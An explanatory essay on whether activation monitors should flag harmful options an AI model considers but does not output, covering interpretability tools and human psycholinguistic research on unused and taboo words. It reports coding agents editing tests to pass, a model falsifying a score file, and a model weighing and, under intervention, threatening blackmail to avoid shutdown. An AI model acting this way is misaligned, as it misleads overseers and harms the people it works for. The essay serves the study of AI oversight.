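# Should oversight of AI models track options they considered but did not output?

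## What does it mean for a model to consider an option it does not output?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next piece. A program around the network picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots work this way, and so do agents, which are systems that write some of their text as commands for a computer to carry out, such as opening a file or sending an email. The people who run these systems oversee them mostly by reading the text and checking the actions. They can also use activation monitors, which analyse the numbers inside the network as it runs to warn of harmful behaviour.

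Those numbers can carry information about an option (a word, an answer or an action the model could produce at a given point) that never appears in the output. Whether a monitor should flag a harmful option of this sort is an open question, and it is hard to pin down because "considered but did not output" can describe several different events.

Imagine that a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test, a short piece of code that runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. The agent can fix the program, or it can edit the test so that the broken program passes, which hides the bug. Suppose it fixes the program and leaves the test alone. Real agents sometimes cheat instead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in which they could edit the test files or hardcode the expected answers, and found explicit cheating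 by two commercial agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues such tricks, including a case where an agent changed the tests of Django, a web framework, despite a constraint against doing so.

### From text to a random draw

A model reads text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool that shows beginners the inside of a model. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. A mechanism called attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, but not later ones. The activation at the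 error message's last token can therefore combine information from the program, the failing test and the user's instructions.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. This gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities p:

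p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the agent is about to name the file it will edit, and only two files have any real chance of being named. Using invented scores, give the program file 3 and the test file 0. At T = 1, the program file has a probability of 0.953 and the test file 0.047. Raising T to 2 increases the test file's probability to 0.18, and lowering T to 0.5 reduces it to about 0.002.

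Once the network has produced the probabilities, a separate routine, the decoder, picks the token. It could always take the most probable one, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give random sampling as the most common method and compare it to rolling a die. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) insist in *The Token Not Taken* that the randomness comes from the decoder. They explain that the same input gives the same probabilities every time under controlled conditions, and that an ordinary network does not branch at random between lines of reasoning. The decoder's random choice can matter a great deal in an agent, because the chosen token joins the text and everything afterwards builds on it.

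If someone runs the coding agent a hundred times from this same point, a procedure known as resampling, it will pick the test file about five times. In the other runs, the test file is "not output" only because random sampling selected a different option. The activations at that point are the same in all hundred runs, so a monitor that reads them there must give the same score to the runs that pick the test file and the runs that don't.

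### How researchers read activations

The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that computes

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here h is an activation, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. To build a probe, researchers collect labelled examples, such as activations from sessions with and without test tampering, and fit w and b to tell them apart. Tillman and Mossing (2025) treat this as the baseline method in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes h. But a probe learns whatever separates its examples. If tests were mentioned more often in the tampering sessions than in the others, the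 probe may have learned to detect mentions of tests instead of tampering.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Tillman and Mossing's version for OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 512,000 entries and used 64 at a time in training. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something recognisable, which researchers identify by looking at the texts on which a feature is most active. One of them may correspond to editing tests, but the dictionaries have gaps that are hard to predict.

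Another approach, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last layer, which produces a ranked list of tokens. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which such lists contained facts that the model had been told to keep secret. The method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that they may not. A refinement called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to correct for this. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, its inventors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured how small changes in a layer's activations shift the model's present and later outputs, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts. The J-lens produces a list of words that the activation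 tends to make the model output, now or later. It covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in sentences instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors, and the trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. A description can express a relation that a list of single words cannot, such as a comparison between two possible repairs. But the descriptions make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, so the researchers trust broad themes and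 claims that recur over neighbouring tokens more than any one detail. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, which rules out reading every token of a long session.

These tools all find information in an activation without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the activation and see whether the output changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the J-lens work, gives an example. The prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens finds it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6, which shows that the model was using the unspoken word to produce its answer.

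An option is represented if information about it can be read from the model's activations, for whatever reason. A represented option is considered if it also takes part in the computation that selects the output. The readers described above show that an option is represented, but only an experiment like the spider swap comes close to showing that it is considered.

### Hits and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a monitor flags 40 of 50 sessions with tampering and 19 of 950 without, the rates are 80% and 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so any monitor can catch more harmful cases by flagging more cases overall. For this reason, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*,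 insist on comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

All of these figures presuppose a decision about what counts as harmful, which is harder to make when the model considers an option but doesn't choose it. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a score file when its task was to improve the system being scored. The J-lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values, and a monitor that flagged this would clearly be correct. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", yet this model never attempted blackmail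 in the unaltered scenario. Whether a flag here is a false alarm depends on the monitor's purpose, which has to be settled before anyone can count false alarms. The flag is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch blackmail, but it might be correct if the monitor is meant to catch models whose computation gives blackmail serious weight.

### What might have happened inside the coding agent

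In the earlier example, the model repaired the program and left the test untouched. The output is the same in each of the following cases, and in each a monitor might find the idea of editing the test in the model's activations.

If the user wrote "do not edit the tests", the concept of editing the tests is present because the prompt mentions it, and it may play no part in the model's choice of what to do. Such an instruction can even strengthen the concept. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to think about something, the lens showed it much more strongly than when they had not mentioned it, though less strongly than when they asked Claude to think about it. Wording can also mislead probes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.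 Mishra and colleagues make a related distinction between a judgment about the request and the model's plan for its reply. One score can mix the two, and a mention of tampering in the prompt is evidence only about the request.

Or the test edit was just a token with a low probability. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability above zero, including those that would begin a command to delete the whole project, so a monitor that flagged every option with a nonzero probability would flag every possible output. Still, small probabilities add up over many sessions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a forecasting method built around the fact that a model can behave well in a small trial and badly somewhere among billions of requests. If the agent edits the test once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of a hundred sessions will miss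 it about 99 times out of 100, while a million sessions will contain about a hundred tampered tests. In the sessions where the edit didn't happen, the model didn't choose it but may not have rejected it either, since nothing in the model need have worked against it.

The agent might also have had several plans at once. As it reads the error message, its activations could represent both changing the program and changing the test's expected answer, before it has settled on either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar case, in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number under a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) containing a clue that even numbers earned a reward. The NLA's descriptions mentioned both odd and even replies, without committing to either. In the coding case, the next file the agent reads, or one draw of the decoder,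 could determine which change it makes.

A rejected option is a considered option that the model's own computation made less likely. An arithmetic example from the same NLA paper illustrates what this could mean. The user asked the model to solve a sum with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, but the model reported 491 anyway. When they traced the computation, they found that a feature for "ends in 91" had outweighed one for "ends in 92". The "ends in 91" feature came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. Similarly, the coding agent would have information that editing the test ends the task quickly, but opposing information, such as that the user needs a working program, would make the edit less likely. Researchers could test this by suppressing the opposing information, which should make the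 edit more common.

The information that counts against an option need not reflect well on the model. When the Anthropic team suppressed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail, so its restraint without the suppression may have depended in part on recognising a staged test. Likewise, a coding agent would look the same from the outside whether it dropped the test edit because the edit defeats the purpose of the task or because its activations carry the information that a reviewer checks every change to the tests.

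Finally, the test edit may have been an intended option, which the agent would have carried out if nothing had intervened. For example, just before issuing the command, the agent might see in a routine listing of the project that the test folder is read-only, and fix the program instead. The log contains no attempt at tampering, and the repair may be excellent, but the agent would have edited the test if the folder had been writable. The distinction from rejection is blurry here, because the agent's own computation drops the edit once it sees that the folder is read-only. But an agent that had already rejected the edit would fix the program even if the folder were writable.

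A monitor that detects "edit the test" in a model's activations could be responding to a phrase in the prompt, an option the model is unlikely to choose, or a plan that the model is still considering, has rejected, or could not carry out because a folder was locked. Which of these, if any, should the monitor flag?

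## What happens in the human mind to words that are activated but not used?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what happens to words that people have in mind but never say. They call a word or meaning active when it is more available than usual, so that the person recognises it or says it sooner. This differs from a model's activations, which are lists of numbers. Researchers can't observe this availability directly, so they infer it from reaction times, eye movements or electrical activity in the brain, and they often disagree about what exactly was active.

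### Two meanings of "bugs"

In the classic experiments, published in 1979, David Swinney played people recorded sentences that contained an ambiguous word. In one, a man finds several bugs in the corner of his room in a government building, and "bugs" could mean insects or hidden microphones. Another version mentions spiders and roaches just before "bugs", which makes clear that they are insects.

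As the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the listener pressed a button to show whether it was a real word. The string could be ANT (related to insects), SPY (related to hidden microphones), SEW (related to neither), or a nonword. People recognise a word faster when something related is already active in their mind, an effect called priming, so a quick response to SPY suggests that the listener had activated the microphone meaning of "bugs".

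Listeners responded faster to both ANT and SPY than to SEW, even after hearing about the spiders and roaches. When the word appeared a few syllables later, only ANT still had an advantage. The listeners had briefly activated the "listening device" meaning of "bugs", which made no sense in the sentence. *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* (Onifer and Swinney, 1981) points out that a listener becomes aware of only one meaning, so asking people what they had considered would have missed the effect.

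Swinney's results left open the possibility that many listeners had activated only one meaning. Hogaboam and Perfetti had proposed in 1975 that people try a word's meanings one at a time, starting with the most common, and stop when one fits. The two meanings of Swinney's words were about equally common, so some listeners would try insects first and stop there, while the rest would try microphones first and then insects. The group's average would then show priming for both meanings.

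Onifer and Swinney chose words with one dominant meaning, which on average 89% of people in a pretest thought of first. Forty students heard 16 such words in sentences. When the sentence supported the common meaning, they still responded 99 milliseconds faster to words related to the rare meaning than to control words. The rare meaning was therefore active, which it should not have been if people stopped at the first meaning that fits.

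A second experiment, with 64 students and 48 ambiguous words, added a test 1.5 seconds later. The table gives the advantage, in milliseconds, of related words over unrelated control words.

| Meaning the sentence supports | Meaning the target relates to | Target shown at once | Target shown 1.5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 34 | 29 |
| Common | Rare | 34 | −3 |
| Rare | Common | 25 | −1 |
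| Rare | Rare | 72 | 52 |

The irrelevant meaning had an advantage at first and none after 1.5 seconds, whether it was the common meaning or the rare one. It probably loses that advantage much sooner. In 1981 Simpson presented the target 150 milliseconds after the ambiguous word and found no priming for the rare meaning when the sentence supported the common one. Simpson took this to mean that people never activate the rare meaning in such sentences. Onifer and Swinney replied that people had already chosen a meaning by then. In a review of this work, *Do resource constraints affect lexical processing?*, Leinenger, Myslín and colleagues (2017) put the typical time for selecting a meaning at 100 to 200 milliseconds. The method can't time the change exactly, because listeners take around 700 milliseconds to press the button and their minds keep working during that time.

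### Words that merely begin the same way

Even an unambiguous word can activate words the speaker didn't mean. Under the cohort model, which William Marslen-Wilson and Alan Welsh proposed in the late 1970s, the first sounds of a spoken word activate every word the listener knows that begins with them. The first two sounds of "candle" activate "candle", "candy", "canopy" and "cattle", along with many others. The "n" then rules out "cattle", the "d" rules out "canopy", and the final "l" leaves only "candle".

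Pienie Zwitserlood tested this in Dutch with the fragment "kapit-", which begins both "kapitein" (captain) and "kapitaal" (capital, in the sense of money). The fragment primed both "boot" (boat) and "geld" (money), but the full word "kapitein" primed only "boot". The listeners had briefly activated the meaning of a word that nobody said, then dropped it because the next sounds didn't match. They didn't need to judge whether "capital" made sense in the sentence or was a good thing to say. Later versions of the model allow for small mismatches in pronunciation and let context help narrow the candidates.

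### Context and frequency change what becomes active

Swinney's results encouraged the view that the mind automatically looks up every meaning of a word, whatever the context, and only then picks one. Eye-movement studies have made the strict version of this view harder to hold. In 1988 Duffy, Morris and Rayner compared how long readers looked at ambiguous words and at unambiguous words of similar length and frequency. *The time course of contextual influences during lexical ambiguity resolution* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2012) summarises the findings from this line of research. When the preceding text gave no clue to the meaning, readers slowed down on words with two equally common meanings, but not on words with one dominant meaning. When the text did point to a meaning, readers no longer slowed down on the balanced words, but they did slow down on words with a dominant meaning if the text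 called for the rarer one.

Surprisingly, a helpful clue can slow reading. Duffy and colleagues explained this with what they called reordered access. All of a word's meanings become active, but common meanings and those the context supports do so sooner. Readers slow down when two meanings become available at about the same time and compete. A clue that favours the rare meaning causes this by making it available sooner, at about the same time as the common meaning, whose timing doesn't change. On this account, context can speed up the relevant meaning, but it doesn't stop the irrelevant one from becoming active.

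The main rival to reordered access held that context doesn't affect which meanings become available, only how easily the reader then fits them into the sentence. The two accounts differ on timing, so Sheridan and Reingold measured when context first makes a difference. Sixty students read 60 words with a dominant meaning, each in two sentences. "Dough", for instance, appeared once with a baker and once with a used-car salesman who wanted to be paid. The times readers spent on the word began to differ between the two contexts 139 milliseconds after their eyes landed on it, and the whole range of times shifted, not just the longest. That is early enough to favour reordered access. Some later studies reduced the slowdown by using stronger contexts, as Leinenger and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect is robust. Parker, Taylor and Rodd, in *Readers Use Recent Experiences With Word Meanings*,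 still describe readers as looking longer at ambiguous words when the sentence turns out to need the rarer meaning.

How strongly an irrelevant meaning is activated depends partly on how often people use the word in that sense. A listener who briefly activates the espionage meaning of "bugs" may therefore know English well enough to recognize that meaning without having any interest in spying.

### "Couch", "sofa" and the sounds of unspoken words

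Speakers, unlike listeners, start with something to express and must find the word for it. Researchers broadly agree that when someone names a picture of a sheep, related ideas such as "goat" also become active, along with the words for them. They disagree about whether the sounds of "goat" become active too.

In the discrete models that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt and colleagues developed, a speaker first selects one word, and only that word activates its sounds. In cascading models, every active word passes some activation to its sounds before the speaker has finished selecting. If cascading models are right, a word the speaker doesn't select can still get quite close to being spoken.

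To test whether the sounds of unspoken alternatives become active, Levelt's group interrupted people who were about to name a picture. *Multiple phonological activation in writing*, a 2024 paper on Chinese, describes the procedure. Participants saw a picture of a sheep, say, and before they could name it, they heard another word and had to judge whether it was real. One such word was "goal", which is unrelated to sheep but sounds like "goat". If the sounds of "goat" were active, the response to "goal" should have changed. The researchers found no such effect, as discrete models predict. However, the activation had to spread from "sheep" to "goat" to "goal", and a weak effect could easily have been too small for reaction times to detect.

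Peterson and Savoy (1998), in *Lexical selection and phonological encoding during language production*, used pictures with two good names, which makes the unspoken word much more likely to become active. *Cascadedness in Chinese written word production* explains the reasoning behind the experiment. Most people call a certain piece of furniture a couch, but some call it a sofa. Participants saw its picture and prepared to name it, but on occasional trials a cue told them to read a printed word aloud instead. They read "count" faster than an unrelated word, as expected if they were about to say "couch", but they also read "soda" faster. The sounds of "sofa" were evidently active too, even though it was the less common name.

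It is less clear how far this result extends, because "sofa" is a correct name for the picture, whereas "goat" is an incorrect name for a sheep. A defender of discrete models could say that speakers sometimes select both of two near-synonyms, so both would activate their sounds without any cascading from an unselected word. Even so, most of the evidence by the mid-2000s favoured some cascading, and results since then have been mixed. *Multiple phonological activation in writing* reports cascading when people write Chinese verbs, while *It Is Not Necessary to Retrieve the Phonological Nodes of Context Objects* reports that Chinese speakers naming one object need not activate the sounds of another object in view.

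At least for close alternatives, then, a speaker can have the sounds of an unused word partly prepared and say the other word without any difficulty. Being well advanced doesn't make a word one that the speaker was about to say by mistake. (Whether speakers check prepared words before uttering them, as they might with a taboo word, is a separate matter.)

### Looking for unsaid words in the brain

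All of these experiments interrupt people with test words or give them carefully built sentences. *The Road Not Taken*, a 2025 preprint, looked for unsaid alternatives in free conversation. It used electrocorticography, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the surface of the brain. It used a language model's ranking of likely continuations at each point in the conversation to identify words that could have come next.

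Each word has an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for words with similar meanings. The researchers fitted models that predict brain activity from embeddings, and looked at the period before each word began. Embeddings of several top-ranked candidates for that word predicted the activity, including candidates that nobody went on to say. An average over the top candidates predicted it better than any single candidate's embedding, and averages over larger sets did better still. The averages still predicted it better than single candidates when the researchers replaced the embeddings with arbitrary numbers, which carry no information about meaning. Models fitted to people listening also worked for people speaking, and vice versa. In behavioural data, people recognised higher-ranked words faster and left shorter gaps before saying them.

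The researchers conclude that the brain activates many alternatives at once. The averages predicted better, but this is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because an average can predict better even when only one word is active at a time. Suppose a sentence leaves "tea" and "coffee" equally likely, and the brain activates only one of them, at random. Code activity for "tea" as 1 and for "coffee" as −1. A model that always predicts "tea" is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. A model that predicts the average, 0, is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Hogaboam and Perfetti raised the same kind of objection to Swinney, and using arbitrary embeddings doesn't remove it.

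A more basic doubt is whether any such signal from before a word begins reflects anticipation. In 2022 Goldstein and colleagues reported that brain activity carries information about a coming word up to two seconds ahead. But words in natural speech depend on their neighbours. If "cup of" often precedes "tea", then activity that is only a response to "cup" will correlate with the embedding of "tea", even if the listener anticipated nothing. Schönmann and colleagues showed in 2025 that a similar pattern appears when the models predict the sound of the speech instead of the brain's response to it, even though a sound recording can't anticipate the next word.

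Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) took up the problem in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, a preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviews. They used two sets of recordings of people listening to stories. Three people had each heard about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes while a scanner measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, and nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on or in the brain had heard a 30-minute podcast. At each moment t before or after a word began, the researchers fitted a separate linear formula,

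predicted activity at t = W_t · x,

where x is the word's embedding and W_t is a table of weights for that moment. They scored each formula by how well its predictions correlated with the real activity.

The early signal appeared up to a second before the word began, and it was stronger for predictable words. It hardly changed when the researchers removed from each embedding whatever the eight preceding words (about two seconds of speech) could account for. Discarding repeated word pairs reduced it only slightly. So correlation between neighbouring embeddings, at least of the kind they could remove, doesn't explain the signal.

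They then tested whether the signal means that the word itself is active early. If it does, the weights that work after a person hears a word should also work before. They took the weights from about 300 milliseconds after the word began, when the score peaked, and applied them to earlier moments. These weights worked for at most 400 milliseconds before the word, and they stopped working before the word once the researchers removed the correlation between earlier and later brain activity. They also added the next word's embedding to the model of the current word. This improved predictions only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. The next word typically starts 230 to 240 milliseconds after the current one, so the improvement came when listeners could hear it.

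Azizpour and colleagues conclude that the early signal isn't early activation of the coming word. One reviewer objected that this assumes the brain represents expected and heard words similarly. An expectation could take a more abstract form, such as a spread of probabilities over possible words, and change form when the word arrives. The researchers replied that their test with the next word's embedding should detect an expectation in any form a linear formula can pick up. They also conceded that their corrections leave some dependencies between words, which might explain the remaining signal. eLife's editors called the findings valuable and the evidence incomplete.

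These findings undercut an inference that *The Road Not Taken* depends on, that a word is already active if its embedding predicts brain activity before the word begins. An embedding can do this, for reasons that remain unclear, without the word being active in the sense that "spy" was for Swinney's listeners. The findings don't refute the preprint, since Azizpour and colleagues studied only listening and tested only the words that people went on to hear. The priming experiments don't depend on the inference, and they remain the better evidence that unused words and meanings become active at all.

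### Does the mind suppress what it doesn't use?

Swinney measured only that SPY lost its advantage. His listeners may have suppressed the microphone meaning, but the loss could also have happened in other ways. Leinenger and colleagues leave the matter open, describing the other meanings as "decaying or being actively inhibited".

In decay, an unused meaning fades because nothing supports it, without any process suppressing it. If a sentence uses "bug" to mean an insect, the rest of the sentence keeps that meaning active while the microphone meaning fades. For a short time the microphone meaning stays slightly more available than it was before the sentence, and then it returns to its usual level. It never falls below that level, so a listener who needs it later finds it no harder to retrieve than usual.

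If the two meanings simply compete, the winner helps keep the other from being chosen. The stronger the insect meaning becomes, the less likely the other meaning is to win, and a close contest takes longer to settle, as the slow readers in the eye-movement studies suggest. The losing meaning may be hard to retrieve for a while afterwards, but only because the winner is still strong. Once the winner fades too, the losing meaning should no longer be hard to retrieve.

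Active inhibition suppresses a word's irrelevant meaning. It could push that meaning's activation below its usual level, so that a person who needs the meaning soon afterwards is slower to access it than if they had never met the word. In the terms used earlier for language models, inhibition would be a form of rejection, whereas decay would only leave a word unchosen.

Morton Ann Gernsbacher, the psychologist most closely associated with the case for suppression, worked with Robertson and Werner on a study in which people read pairs of sentences ending in the same ambiguous word. The Gernsbacher Lab's *Experiment 5 Materials (Sub/Dom2)* include a sentence about a woman who was "eighty and still sharp", followed by one about making sure that a point was sharp. When the word's meaning changed between the sentences, people took longer over the second than they did in a control condition. Inhibition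 predicts this delay, because readers who suppressed the blade-related meaning to understand the first sentence would find it harder to reach a moment later.

However, the delay has another possible explanation. The clever sense of "sharp" could still have been active when readers reached the second sentence, and could have competed with the other sense. That would have slowed readers down even if nothing had happened to the unused sense. Reading times for the repeated word can't easily separate these explanations, since either would slow the reader down. Binder and Morris (2011) found that when readers met an ambiguous word twice in continuous text, first in its rarer meaning and then in its common one, they didn't slow down on the word itself the second time, but did slow down shortly after it. This is hard to explain if readers had pushed the common meaning below its usual level, because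 they should then have had trouble at the word itself.

A target such as SPY tests the losing meaning more directly because it is unrelated to the winning one. If inhibition had pushed the losing meaning below its usual level, people should have responded more slowly to words related to it than to unrelated words. In Onifer and Swinney's experiment, the differences after 1.5 seconds were −3 and −1 milliseconds, effectively zero. This result fits decay and competition, but it also fits a milder inhibition that only returns a meaning to its usual level, or one that wears off within 1.5 seconds. It is therefore evidence only against strong and lasting suppression.

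The idea that unused meanings fade gradually also faces a difficulty. Leinenger and colleagues had people read ambiguous words with no early clue to their meaning, then either a short or a long stretch of text before the meaning became clear. If an unselected meaning fades steadily, it should be harder to recover after the longer stretch. Readers did find the rarer meaning harder to recover, but it was equally hard after short and long stretches. Perhaps readers pick one meaning at once, and the other drops quickly to a level where it stays. Or they may keep both meanings available without extra effort, each with a strength that matches how common it is. In an earlier experiment, Miyake, Just and Carpenter had found that extra words did make the rarer meaning harder to recover for readers with mid-range memory spans, though the effect was not reliable across the sentences they used.

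Some traces last longer, but they come from meanings that people have used. After hearing an ambiguous word in its rarer sense, people are more likely to interpret it that way when they meet it again, for up to about 40 minutes. The effect persists even if they hear the word in its common sense in between. Choosing the common meaning apparently doesn't erase the effect of the earlier use, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which selecting one meaning lastingly weakens the other. These experiments didn't test whether a meaning that was active for a fraction of a second but never selected leaves a similar trace. They also gave participants no reason to withhold a word, as speakers have when an obscenity comes to mind.

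## How do people stop a forbidden word, and can an observer detect it?

Obscenities seldom come to mind at predictable times, so psychologists prompt them with the SLIP task ("spoonerisms of laboratory-induced predisposition"), which Motley and Baars introduced in 1976. A spoonerism swaps the first sounds of two words, as in "queer old dean" for "dear old queen". The task is the closest human parallel to a harmful option that a model represents but doesn't output.

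### How the task works

A participant silently reads pairs of words shown on a screen for about a second each. Every so often, an unpredictable signal tells the participant to say the latest pair aloud, so they have to be ready to say any pair. Just before a critical pair, the experimenter shows a few pairs whose first sounds are in the opposite order. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "barred dorm" and "bought dog" followed by "darn bore". After two pairs whose words start with b and then d, some people say "barn door" instead.

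The experimenter can also choose a word pair that becomes obscene when its first sounds are swapped. "Tool kits" becomes "cool tits", while the control pair "tool carts" becomes "cool tarts". The obscene phrase never appears on the screen, so if it affects the participants, they must have formed it themselves.

Motley, Camden and Baars compared the two kinds of pair in work published in 1981 and 1982. Participants made fewer slips when the slip would have been obscene. The researchers also measured the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, which increases with emotional arousal. The response was higher on taboo trials, even when the participant made no slip. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020), in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, take this to mean that people make the slip internally and edit it out before they speak.

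Neither result alone would show this. People might make fewer obscene slips because the obscene phrase never became active, and their skin might respond because they noticed a rude pun. Together the results are stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive, because a person who notices the pun may read the next words more carefully.

The drop in slips is also small in absolute terms. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal*, gave 32 German-speaking students 152 taboo and 152 neutral pairs each. The students slipped on 0.43% of the taboo trials and 0.91% of the neutral ones, or about 65 slips in nearly 10,000 trials.

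Thieffry and colleagues didn't find the drop. Their 55 French-speaking students made 21 taboo slips and 16 neutral ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the 32 taboo pairs accounted for 17 of the 21 taboo slips, so the result depends heavily on a few phrases. But the students said nothing on 30 taboo trials, compared with 7 neutral ones. Silence is also a way to avoid saying a word, but a count of slips doesn't include it.

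### Looking for the act of stopping in the brain

In 2012 Severens and colleagues ran the task in a brain scanner that tracks blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are more active. On taboo trials, they found more activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region near the front of the brain that many researchers associate with stopping an action. They suggested that people internalise the social rule against obscenity, and that the rule then works like an external stop signal.

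But *The neurobiology of taboo language processing* (Hansen, McMahon and de Zubicaray, 2019) points out that the same region may also respond when something distracts a person. In the study, 23 people named pictures with a word printed over each one. They were slower when the word was taboo, and activity rose in a brain network that included the left inferior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. An earlier experiment by Hansen and colleagues masked the printed words in a way that should have kept people from preparing to say them, but taboo words still slowed naming. Distraction could explain that delay even if people had no prepared word to stop.

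Attention explains the SLIP results less easily. In the picture task, participants see the taboo word, but in the SLIP task it can grab their attention only after their own minds have produced it. So even if attention explains the results, the forbidden word became active. It is still unclear whether the brain signal comes from stopping the word or only from the word being active.

The same doubt applies to a 34-person scanner study by Teghipco, Okada and colleagues (2023), *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production*. Participants silently mouthed or imagined tongue twisters, some of which invited obscene slips, and pressed a button to report whether they had made a mistake. When they reported no mistake, the tongue twisters that invited obscene slips produced more activity than neutral ones in the left posterior middle temporal gyrus, which helps people find words.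 The researchers take this as evidence that people corrected errors internally. However, this region might also become more active because an obscene word had come to mind, whether or not anything needed correcting.

Electrical recordings from the scalp have more precise timing. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues excluded seven people whose recordings were too noisy, then averaged each remaining person's recordings over about 64 trials of each kind. A negative wave appeared over the front of the head about half a second after the critical pair, and it was larger on taboo trials. The researchers attribute it to conflict between the correct phrase and the swapped one.

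This is weak evidence. The researchers chose the period for their test, 600 to 800 milliseconds after the pair appeared, by looking at where the waves differed most. Even so, the overall difference between taboo and neutral trials was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Only one of the six electrodes they tested, at the front of the midline, showed a significant difference (p = 0.03).

Other studies have found differences at other times. In 2011 Severens and colleagues reported one about 600 milliseconds after the signal to speak and none after the word pair, the reverse of the 2020 result. Robert, Weiblen and colleagues (2024), in *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, found a difference 250 to 400 milliseconds after the signal to speak in 19 patients with Tourette syndrome, a condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds. The 23 people in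 their comparison group didn't show it, although both groups made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones. An observer couldn't rely on any of these waves to catch a person suppressing a word, because they emerge only from averages over many trials and don't reliably appear at the same moment.

### How do speakers check what they are about to say?

Speakers seem to check their words before they say them. Sometimes they break off an error almost as soon as they start it, as in "v- horizontal". Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that hearing one's own error, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds, yet many interruptions come about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. Lackner and Tuller found that speakers still caught errors when loud noise drowned out their voices, and caught them faster than when they could hear themselves.

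Willem Levelt proposed that speakers listen to their planned speech much as they listen to other people, and Roelofs (2020) defends a version of this account in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*. In this account, before a person says "cat", the planned sounds pass to the system that understands speech without going through the ears. Another process compares the word this system recognises with the word the speaker meant to say. If they don't match, the speaker can stop or correct the word before saying it.

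Özdemir, Roelofs and Levelt showed people pictures and asked them to press a button if the picture's name contained a particular sound, such as the "t" in "cat", without saying the name aloud. Their speed depended on how far the sound was from the word's uniqueness point, where no other word begins with the same sounds. That point affects how fast listeners recognise speech, but in this experiment it didn't affect how fast people named the pictures aloud. This suggests that people were listening to a word they hadn't spoken. Gauvin and Hartsuiker object that the participants were silent, so the result may not apply to ordinary talking, and that people may just have responded faster to sounds that were easier to predict.

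Patients with brain damage pose a harder problem for the listening account. One woman could understand almost no speech or other sounds, but she still corrected many of her own pronunciation errors. Other patients understand speech well and notice other people's mistakes but miss their own. Roelofs replies that damage could affect the comparison step, or the link that carries planned speech to the comprehension system, without affecting the ability to understand others.

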